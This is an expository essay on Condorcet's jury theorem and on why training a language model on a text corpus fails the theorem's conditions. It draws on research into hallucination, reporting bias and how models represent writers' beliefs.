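# The Conditions of Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Why Training on a Text Corpus Does Not Meet Them

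## The jury theorem and how a language model learns from text

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that decide by vote. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that voters judge independently and are each right more often than wrong. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, a larger group does better than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost certain to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785.

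Political theorists cite the jury theorem in defence of democracy. Computer scientists use it too, and *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) describes it as the foundation of ensemble methods, in which several programs answer the same question and a vote among them settles the result. More recently, people have used the same idea to explain language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text by millions of people, so its answers can look like the verdict of an enormous jury. Whether that comparison holds depends on what the theorem requires and what happens when a language model trains on text.

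### The theorem

Laplace and Poisson took up Condorcet's ideas, Poisson in an 1837 work on criminal juries. According to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983), the subject was then neglected for more than a hundred years, until Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958. Condorcet's own text does not follow modern mathematics, so the theorem that people now cite is a later formal version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a standard formulation, which in plain words is as follows.

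Suppose $n$ people each vote for one of two answers to a question, and exactly one answer is correct. The group decides by majority rule, and $n$ is odd so that no tie can occur. Every voter has the same competence $p$, the probability of voting for the correct answer, and $p$ is above one half. The voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right does not change the probability that the others are right. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with $n$ and converges to 1.

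To compute that probability, add up all the ways in which a majority can be right:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of correct votes, and the sum starts at the smallest majority. The term $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability that $k$ particular people are right and the rest are wrong, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways to choose those $k$ people.

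Take three voters with $p = 0.6$. All three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$. Exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a small gain on 0.6. The gain grows with the group, provided that $p$ is on the good side of one half:

| Competence of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
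| 0.6 | 0.648 | about 0.75 | about 0.98 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | about 0.53 | about 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | about 0.25 | about 0.02 |

The bottom row mirrors the top one. If each voter is right only four times in ten, the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98 times in a hundred. Grofman and colleagues include the general result in their statement of the theorem. If each voter is right less than half the time, the probability of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows. At exactly one half, group size makes no difference.

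The middle row shows that when voters are barely better than a coin, the majority's accuracy still approaches certainty, but slowly. It takes about 10,000 voters at $p = 0.51$ to match 101 at $p = 0.6$. Accuracy rises much faster with more reliable voters. Grofman and colleagues note that at $p = 0.8$, thirteen voters already have a better than 99% chance of a correct majority.

The convergence follows from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent trials approaches its expected value. Each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands on the truth with probability $p$. As the number of voters $n$ grows, the share of correct votes approaches $p$, so if $p$ is above one half, the majority is almost certainly correct. The standard deviation of the share, which measures its typical distance from $p$, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.6$ and 101 voters, the standard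 deviation is about 0.05, so the share would have to fall about two standard deviations below $p$ for the majority to be wrong. With 1,001 voters, it would have to fall more than six standard deviations below.

This does not yet show that every enlargement of the group helps, and Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, call that part the harder one to prove. One route is to add voters two at a time. Two newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing vote hangs by a single vote. If the correct answer is one vote short of a majority, two correct newcomers rescue it. If the correct answer has a majority of one, two mistaken newcomers destroy it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

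$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly the last, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds one half. At $p = 0.6$, going from one voter to three adds 0.048, going from three to five adds about 0.035, and each further pair adds less.

The theorem thus concludes both that a group's reliability grows with its size and that it approaches certainty. A group whose reliability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and then levelled off would fit the first conclusion and contradict the second, and some later theorems with weaker conditions predict this pattern. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the first conclusion as a sound version of "the wisdom of crowds" but want to drop the second, because almost no real group fits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a theorem that implies infallibility can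 be read as an argument against its own premises, an idea that is also useful for language models.

### Next-token training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook in draft, explains how a model learns to do this well. Developers first assemble a corpus, a very large body of text made up mostly of web pages, with books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code added. Many use the collection of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes snapshots of the web, each with billions of pages. Filtering software then removes duplicates and pages that score badly for quality.

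Training runs through this text position by position. At each position the model receives the text so far and produces its probabilities, and the token that in fact comes next in the corpus serves as the right answer. In the textbook's example the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the rest spread over other words. The corpus continues with "all". The model's penalty at this position, its loss, is minus the natural logarithm of 0.44, about 0.82. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would have been about 0.11, and at 0.01 about 4.6. Over a corpus of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the total is

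$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

An optimisation procedure then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower this loss. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the answers the model is trained to predict.

The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true. If a page in the corpus has a false sentence, the loss is lowest when the model gives that sentence high probability. Jurafsky and Martin note that the training algorithm has no way to enforce that what a model generates is correct.

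The loss is lowest when the probability a model gives each continuation matches that continuation's share in the corpus. Suppose that a yes-or-no question occurs many times in a corpus, followed by "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. If the model gives "yes" the probability $q$, its average loss is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$. That is about 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, about 0.76 at $q = 0.9$, and lowest, at about 0.61, when $q = 0.7$. Real text seldom repeats a passage word for word, so a model has to estimate most such shares from similar passages, but the loss still favours matching the frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write that the model learns the distribution of language in its corpus, which inevitably contains errors and half-truths.

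A model at this stage is called a base model, and it continues text. If it is given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, depending on what tends to follow such a question on the web. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses chosen examples of good answers, ratings of answers, and tasks whose results a program can check.

The relative sizes of the two phases are public for a few models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The second used 100 billion, concentrated on mathematics, code and factual questions, and the third added long documents. All three count as training of the base model, although the second deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.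 *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the whole of post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the first stage.

Post-training can change a model's answers a good deal, even though it accounts for less than one percent of the text. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced false answers, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. So when a chatbot does not repeat a popular error, the reason may be post-training rather than the crowd of authors. An argument based on the crowd therefore has to hold for the base model, before any post-training.

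### From many authors to a reliable answer

The inference that this report examines has three premises:

1. Many people wrote the corpus.
2. The model's answer to a question combines what those people wrote.
3. By the jury theorem, a combination of many people's views is reliable.

It would follow that the model's answer is reliable, and more reliable than most of the people who wrote the text.

Few writers set out the argument in this form, but parts of it are common. A forum post, *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, puts the upper limit of a large model's ability at the wisdom of the crowd, which exceeds that of its individual members. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats a web-scale corpus as a set of samples from a society's collective knowledge, which next-token training approximates. In *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* (2024), Owain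 Evans describes a model as a weighted vote over documents, though he considers this picture inaccurate.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is more plausible than one might expect because of how software turns the model's probabilities into an answer. In the example above, the model assigns 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no". If software picks an answer at random according to those probabilities, it gives "yes" seven times in ten, and its answer is no more reliable than that of a single passage drawn at random from the corpus. But developers usually sharpen the probabilities first, with a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.7 becomes about 0.84, and at 0.1 it exceeds 0.999, so the software almost always gives the more frequent answer.

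*Transcendence* (2024) treats the corpus as the work of many experts and shows that a model that only reproduces their distribution cannot beat the best of them. Sampling at low temperature can beat the best expert if the model's single most probable answer is better than that expert's. The paper compares such sampling to a majority vote between the experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) continues this work with simulated experts. It distinguishes three ways for a model to outdo its sources: skill denoising, which resembles a vote, and skill selection and skill generalization, which mostly do not.

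The second premise therefore has a mechanism behind it, but that does not establish how well real models fit it. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) make the premise an explicit working assumption: the more often people in the data endorse a statement, the more likely the model is to accept it. They compared 35 models with 2,046 people on 4,407 everyday statements, treating a model's probability of "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that agrees. They then scored how commonsensical each statement is in the imaginary population and among the real people. These two sets of scores correlated at 0.43 for the best models, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. The models' answers thus somewhat resemble human opinion but fall well short of a faithful tally of it. The comparison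 is a little unfair to the premise, because the participants were not the people who wrote the corpora and many of the models had gone through post-training, which Nguyen and colleagues suspect of pushing answers towards 0 or 100%.

A model also has nothing to combine when a fact appears only once in its corpus. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, a base model's rate of false answers should be at least the share of such facts that occur only once in the corpus. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear a single time, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the corpus is correct.

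The argument depends mainly on its third premise, and a simple calculation shows that at least part of that premise is false. Suppose that a million authors met all the theorem's conditions with a competence of 0.51. The majority would then be wrong only if the number of correct answers fell twenty standard deviations below its expected value, which for practical purposes never happens. A model that returned the majority's answer would therefore make no mistakes on two-answer questions. Base models do make mistakes on such questions, including ones that the web covers extensively. So either the model does not return the majority's answer, or the authors do not meet the conditions.

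Which conditions, then? Grofman and colleagues list five assumptions for the theorem: independent voters, equal competence, simple majority, two alternatives of which one is correct, and even odds beforehand as to which one it is. Most modern statements leave out the last, and the formula for $P_n$ makes no use of it. Two further requirements are missing from the list because a real jury meets them without trying. Every juror answers the question before the court, and every juror votes once. With a corpus neither goes without saying. The full set that the third premise needs is therefore this, with the place where each condition enters the calculation:

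- **Two answers, one of them correct whatever the voters think.** All mistaken votes then fall on the same answer, and more than half is enough to decide.
- **Judgments.** Each person has answered the stated question, and the answer is what that person believes. These are the votes that $k$ counts.
- **One vote each, all of equal weight, under majority rule.** The formula counts heads. It has no place for a person who votes a thousand times.
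- **Independence.** Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 to get the chance that two voters are both right is legitimate only if neither one's being right bears on the other's.
- **Competence above one half, the same for everyone.** A single $p$ stands for every voter in the formula, and the sign of $2p-1$ decides whether the crowd gets better with size or worse.

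## A question with two answers, one of them correct

The first condition of the jury theorem is that the question and its two possible answers are fixed before anyone votes, and that exactly one answer is correct whatever the voters think. A criminal trial meets this condition. The jury must decide whether the defendant committed the crime, the possible verdicts are guilty and not guilty, and what the defendant did makes one of them correct.

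The theorem requires one of the two answers to be correct, because otherwise the voters' competence has no meaning. Correctness must also be independent of the vote. If the majority's choice were correct because the majority chose it, the majority could never be wrong and there would be nothing to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore requires that the correct answer not depend on who belongs to the group or on how its members deliberate and count their votes.

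Questions of taste may fail the condition. A person who answers yes to "Is coriander delicious?" may be expressing a liking rather than a belief, in which case no fact makes the answer right or wrong. Value questions are harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist and what they are. But the theorem does not require moral facts independent of all human opinion. According to the encyclopedia, a standard that a society set before the vote would be enough.

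In politics, it adds, the problem is more often that the question is ambiguous. The question in a presidential election might be which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and a vote can be correct on one reading and incorrect on the other. Some questions, such as "Would this tax be good for me?", have a different correct answer for each voter. There are jury theorems for such votes, but in them the majority finds what is good for most voters, not a single fact that all of them were trying to judge.

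### More than two answers

The restriction to two answers is the least important part of the condition. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to any finite number of answers by replacing majority rule with plurality rule. They assume that one answer is correct, that voters are independent, and that the probability of choosing a given answer is the same for every voter. Each voter must also be more likely to choose the correct answer than any one wrong answer. The correct answer is then more likely than any other to win, and its probability of winning converges to 1 as the group grows.

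In one of their examples, each voter chooses the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3. Most voters are therefore wrong, yet the correct answer pulls ahead:

| Voters | Correct answer comes first alone | Each wrong answer comes first alone |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.419 | 0.178 |
| 31 | 0.581 | 0.162 |
| 51 | 0.666 | 0.133 |
| 71 | 0.726 | 0.108 |

Ties account for the rest. The law of large numbers again explains why larger groups do better. Among $n$ voters, the correct answer's expected lead over one rival is $0.1n$ votes, and the standard deviation of that lead is about $0.83\sqrt{n}$. With 71 voters both are about 7, so the rival often gets more votes. With 1,000 voters the expected lead is 100 and the standard deviation about 26, so the rival is very unlikely to get more votes. When the margin is thin, the group must be much larger. List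 and Goodin calculate that if each voter chooses the correct answer with probability 0.34 and each of two rivals with probability 0.33, the correct answer has only a 0.489 probability of finishing alone in first place among 1,001 voters.

The correct answer wins in the example because the wrong votes split between two rivals. Suppose we instead ask the same voters, "Is it the first answer?" If the supporters of the other two say no, 60% of the votes are now wrong, and a large group will almost certainly reject the truth. Only the list of alternatives has changed, not the voters' beliefs. List and Goodin set aside the question of how anyone arrives at that list. This is harmless for a jury, since the law supplies the possible verdicts.

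### Very specific truths and linked questions

Some yes-or-no questions are similarly lopsided. In the encyclopedia's example, a panel judges whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, the evidence may fit 2.2 or 2.4 just as well, so few experts will say yes. If it won't, nearly everyone will correctly say no.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a claim is true in one case out of twenty, and that experts recognise it 20% of the time when it is true and reject it 98% of the time when it is false. Their overall competence is $0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.98$, or about 0.94. This is well above one half, as Condorcet's version requires, yet a large panel deciding by majority vote would almost always reject the claim when it was true. The experts do not meet the condition of a later version, the Conditional Jury Theorem, which requires competence above one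 half whichever answer is correct. Another later version avoids this problem by allowing competence to fall below one half some of the time. Plurality rule might also help the panel. If each expert named a figure to the nearest tenth of a degree, 2.3 would only need more votes than any other single figure.

A further difficulty arises when several questions are logically connected. Suppose that a defendant is liable if he did a certain act and his contract forbade it, and that three judges vote as follows:

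| | Did he do it? | Did the contract forbid it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. A larger court can have the same problem. Suppose the defendant did the act, the contract forbade it, and each judge recognises each fact with probability 0.7, independently of the other. A judge then accepts both with probability 0.49, and so finds the defendant liable slightly less than half the time. A large enough court would almost certainly be right about both premises and wrong about the conclusion. The court could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly. According to the encyclopedia, which method is more reliable depends roughly on whether the voters are more competent on the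 premises or on the conclusion.

A language model that gave the majority's answer to each question could contradict itself in the same way, even if no author in its corpus did.

### Strings instead of answers

People wrote the recipes, forum replies and court filings in a corpus for their own reasons, and nobody had put a common question to them. Whether such texts count as judgments at all is a separate problem. Nobody drew up a list of possible answers either. Next-token training distributes probability over strings, which are sequences of tokens, and many different strings can correspond to one answer.

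The probabilities of all possible strings sum to one, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with GPT-3, a 2020 model, and the question of which North American country has the most people. The model gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" as an option, "Canada" gets the higher probability, because people so rarely write "U.S. of A.". Holtzman and colleagues conclude that picking the most probable string favours answers with fewer paraphrases.

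This can defeat a true majority. Suppose 60% of the relevant texts state the truth, in five wordings with 12% each, and the other 40% repeat a single false slogan. A model that matches these frequencies states the truth 60% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the truth gets $5 \times 0.12^2 = 0.072$ against $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the slogan, and its share falls to about 31%. If the software always picks the likeliest wording, it picks the slogan every time. Lowering the temperature, which was supposed to make the output follow the majority, therefore makes the false answer more likely in this example.

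The calculation assumes that the six wordings begin with different tokens, because the software sharpens probabilities one token at a time. If all five true wordings began with "No" and the slogan with "Yes", "No" would lead by 60 to 40 at the first token, and sharpening would favor the true answer.

Splitting can also help the truth. Suppose that 30% of the texts state it in one wording, while the other 70% are false and take ten forms with 7% each. The true string is then by far the most likely. The probabilities of the strings are the same whether the ten forms are different falsehoods or ten wordings of one falsehood. If they are different falsehoods, this is an example of List and Goodin's result. But if they are wordings of one falsehood, most texts agree on a wrong answer, and the true string is the most likely only because the texts that state the truth all use the same wording.

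*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows how easily one can mistake this effect for a preference for truth. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems with equal amounts of correct and incorrect working. When all the errors followed one false rule, the models gave the correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one in 47% of comparisons. With two false rules, the figure rose to 79%. But the correct solutions' share of the probability, counted against all the false ones together, stayed at about 48%. An earlier version of the paper treated the rise as its main evidence for how models filter out errors, an interpretation Krestnikov later withdrew.

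The arithmetic leaves out how varied phrasing affects learning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on varied restatements of the same fact, along with questions about it and its implications. Models trained on the varied examples were better at applying the fact or combining it with others, while repeating the single sentence more often brought no consistent improvement. A model may therefore learn more from five phrasings than their separate frequencies suggest. But the experiment measured how well a model can use a fact, not whether it will produce that fact rather than a popular slogan.

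### Putting the question afterwards

A defender of the jury comparison can reply that the user supplies the missing question. If someone types "Did the defendant do it? Answer yes or no", the model has a question with two answers. For many purposes this works. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, listed the possible answers in the prompt and added an example or two of how to respond. In most cases this left too little probability on other wordings to change which answer came first. For instance, if one option has 0.55 and the next 0.35, the remaining 0.10 cannot close the gap even if it all belongs to paraphrases of the second.

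Listing the answers did not always make the models more accurate, and it made some base models much less accurate. Large models are also still sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters in English and Spanish, scoring each option by its best paraphrase instead of its original wording. This narrowed the gap between the scores in the two languages, which suggests that phrasing had caused part of it.

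The wording of the question also matters. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but individual answers often switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Wording can also affect people's answers in a survey, but rephrasing the question after they have voted cannot change the count. A model receives a prompt after its training texts have been written, and it estimates how texts like those would continue from the prompt. If the estimate changes with a paraphrase, it is not a count of fixed votes.

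The other reply is that one can count responses with the same meaning together before looking for a winner. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues did this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), sampling 50 responses to each question. For trivia and other factual questions, a second language model grouped the responses, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The most frequent answer won, which is plurality rule applied to meanings. In base models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, the winner's share roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer that got about 70% of the responses was right about 70% of the time. This held for small and large models, and for both one-word and full-sentence answers. Post-training often made models overconfident.

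Grouping phrases by meaning repairs the splitting, but someone has to decide which phrases belong together. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a patient assessment in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt. The most likely phrase changes, but the total stays at 0.60. Dixon notes that the language model does not supply the map from phrases to meanings, and he wants researchers to specify it in advance.

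Automatic grouping comes fairly close to human grouping. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), several methods reached a pairwise agreement of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 with a human rater. Better software would not settle the harder cases, which require a choice. For example, whether "about two degrees" and "2.3 degrees" are the same answer depends on what one wants to know, and the choice can change which answer wins.

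For a factual question with agreed alternatives, a careful user can largely restore this condition, but the model's responses still do not behave like the votes of Condorcet's jury. If 70% of a million independent and competent voters chose the same answer, it would almost certainly be correct. In the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, an answer given in 70% of responses was wrong about 30% of the time.

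## Whether a corpus contains judgments that can be counted

The jury theorem assumes that each voter gives one judgment on the question asked, and that this judgment states what the voter believes. A juror can vote against her own belief, but the court at least knows who voted, on which question, and what each answer was.

A corpus contains text, which is only loosely related to judgments. If Anna thinks that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, that is one judgment on a yes-or-no question, whether she has written ten posts about it or none. The token "arthritis" expresses no view. The sentence "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" does express a view, but it could come from a joke or a list of popular myths. It becomes an assertion when someone puts it forward as true, and people sometimes assert things they don't believe. Someone who quotes the sentence is repeating another person's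 assertion and may believe the opposite. To count votes in a corpus, we would have to find the sincere assertions, match each one to a person, and keep one per person.

### Text that contains an answer but no vote

Much writing contains an answer to the question without being anyone's judgment on it. A novelist can have a grandmother warn a child about cracking his knuckles without agreeing with her. A satirist may repeat the claim because it is absurd. A company that sells joint supplements has a reason to print it whether or not it is true. Exam writers include wrong answers on purpose. In a set of questions with four options and one correct answer each, the author believes three quarters of the options are wrong.

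Training uses all of this text. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models trained on invented documents, without any questions about them, became better at predicting the answers to such questions. Training on ordinary web text alone had no such effect. So a document can supply an answer even if nobody asserted what it says. Fiction also affects predictions unrelated to answers. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) reports that training on fiction improved a model's predictions of words such as "you" and "could" in Wikipedia articles.

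Denials make judgments hard to count because a denial normally repeats the claim it denies. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives an example from Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 instances of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The majority is right, but the second count doesn't show that 126 writers believed the Sun circles the Earth because, as Gordon and Van Durme point out, such an extraction can come from a sentence that denies the claim or from a fantastical text.

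Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tried to separate documents that support a claim from those that only mention it. For each of twelve disputed medical claims, they searched open corpora for documents where both keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", occurred within 200 characters of each other. A language model then classified up to 100 documents per claim as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. In Dolma, one of these corpora, 31% of the documents that took a side on vaccines and autism supported the link. The figure was 61% for fluoride as a cause of cancer and 66% for magnets as a treatment for arthritis.

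The same researchers tested the claims on three models whose corpora are public. None of the three produced a denial of the claims about fluoride and magnets. In the two models for which the researchers report the comparison, support for a claim followed the share of supporting documents more closely than their raw number. This is some evidence that a document denying a claim counts against it in training, but it rests on twelve claims and on fairly small models that had already gone through post-training. Even this careful count is of documents rather than judgments, and many of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, where an assertion may be a sales pitch.

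### Judgments that leave no text

Most people with an opinion on whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis have never written it down. The theorem can still apply, since it covers whichever independent and competent people do vote, even if others abstain. But the count is skewed when the decision to write depends on the answer. Suppose that 600 people out of a thousand think knuckle cracking is harmless and 400 think it causes arthritis. A warning seems more worth passing on than a reassurance, so suppose also that one in twenty of the worried people write about it and one in a hundred of the others do. The corpus then has 20 texts for the claim and 6 against, so 77% of the texts support a view that 60% of the people reject.

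Other judgments go unwritten because everyone shares them. How often people write about something can therefore differ greatly from how often it happens or how widely it is true, a gap that Gordon and Van Durme named reporting bias. In counts from about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" occurred about 18 million times and the corresponding phrases for the spleen 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has one. Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, even though a motorcycle in the United States crashed about once every 122,000 miles and a plane about once every 80 million.

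Gordon and Van Durme attribute the gap to the purposes of communication, since people leave out what their readers already know and write about what interests them. The omitted facts still leave some trace. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A system that can use such hints may recover beliefs that almost nobody states.

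Larger language models seem able to do this in some cases. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models to choose the typical colour of each of 521 objects from eleven options. Colour is a good test because writers mention it when it is unusual. For example, "green banana" is more common in Google's collection of books than "yellow banana". Choosing the colour that most often precedes an object's name in those books gave the right answer 36% of the time, and earlier small models did about as well. The largest model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, reached 65% after seeing five examples. On objects with a single typical colour, it reached 81%, compared with 44% for the book counts.

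As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, the correlation of its answers with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the counts cover only neighbouring words in one collection of books, and that the models may have learned the usual colours from longer passages elsewhere. But if large models get the colour right where the most frequent phrase is wrong, they are not just counting phrases.

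A larger corpus does not always help. Text describes almost no impossible events, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models correctly give such events low probability. The models had more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, which the paper attributes partly to reporting bias.

The clearest recent test concerns models that learn from pictures and their captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) noted that captions seldom mention what is absent from a picture or what happened before or after it. They tested 32 such models from the OpenCLIP family, which varied in size and amount of training data. Increasing scale did not improve performance on questions about before and after, and improved it very little on questions with "not". Some commercial models with undisclosed training data did much better. OpenAI's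 o1 scored 97% on before and after, but only 65% on "not".

Kamath and colleagues then had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With a standard instruction, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% described something before or after the moment of the photograph. When the instruction requested such content, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Presumably the people who wrote the standard captions could see just as well what was missing from the pictures, but had no reason to mention it because, unlike jurors, they were not asked.

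A model may learn an unstated fact and still fail to use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve language models often overlooked a task's unstated requirements, such as having the car at the car wash. Numbers in the task made this worse. Yet the models could often produce the missing common sense once the researchers removed the original framing.

### What the training loss adds up

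A vote count and a training loss are both sums, but they run over different things. If $b_i$ is 1 when person $i$ believes that the answer is yes, and 0 otherwise, the number of yes votes among $n$ people is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i.$$

The training loss adds up one penalty for every token in the corpus. It has no variable for who wrote a token, which question the text answers, or whether the writer meant what they wrote. If an author's name appears in the text, the model is trained to predict its tokens like any others.

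Writers' beliefs can influence training only through the words they choose. Two corpora could be identical letter for letter even if one was written by sincere people and the other by hired writers who believed none of it. Any model would have the same loss on both, so training with the same settings would produce the same model. But in a jury, the two corpora would be different sets of votes.

The table illustrates this with the passage "My aunt swears that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It doesn't." Each word and full stop counts as one token, and each token has an invented but plausible probability and the resulting loss.

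| Token | Probability | Loss | Does the prediction bear on the disputed claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.01 | 4.61 | no |
| aunt | 0.02 | 3.91 | no |
| swears | 0.01 | 4.61 | no |
| that | 0.30 | 1.20 | no |
| cracking | 0.001 | 6.91 | no |
| your | 0.40 | 0.92 | no |
| knuckles | 0.70 | 0.36 | no |
| causes | 0.30 | 1.20 | yes: the aunt's view |
| arthritis | 0.60 | 0.51 | yes: the aunt's view |
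| . | 0.70 | 0.36 | no |
| It | 0.05 | 3.00 | no |
| doesn't | 0.25 | 1.39 | yes: the writer's view |
| . | 0.60 | 0.51 | no |

The writer's own judgment accounts for 1.39 of the total of about 29.5, or 5%. The word "cracking" contributes about five times as much as that judgment, because it is hard to guess what an aunt might swear to. Training on "causes" and "arthritis" makes the model more likely to produce a claim the writer rejects, at least after words like "My aunt swears that". Whether the effect spreads to other contexts depends on how well the model distinguishes reported claims from the writer's own.

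### Inferring who is writing

Writers' beliefs affect their words, so a model that detects those effects will predict better. Suppose that half the writers in a corpus believe the knuckle claim, and that each writer states his or her own view 95% of the time when the subject comes up. A model with no information about the writer can do no better than give each view a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. If the model can infer the writer's view from earlier sentences, it can give that view a probability of 0.95, which lowers the average loss to about 0.20. Lowering the loss can therefore require the model to develop a variable for belief, even though the loss function does not include one.

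This is the main objection to treating a corpus as mere strings, and *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small demonstration of it. Andreas generated an imaginary encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. No article had an author label. Andreas trained a small network to predict the next token, then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal state at the fifth token of each article. The classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the internal state to its average for one type of author, the network produced statements matching that type 89% of the time.

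Andreas cites similar results for text by real authors, although they are messier. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Changing the value of that unit changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, extend the idea from particular beliefs to truthfulness. They hypothesize that reliable sources resemble one another, for instance in style, so a model can group them into a truthful "persona" and write as one of them. They tested Alpaca, a post-trained model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A classifier could use Alpaca's internal state after the question alone to predict whether the coming answer would be true, but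 only moderately well, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. The training answers contained no facts that would help with the test, so something more general must have changed. But Alpaca may not have learned to tell true from false. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, and on a separate set of misconceptions Alpaca improved only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

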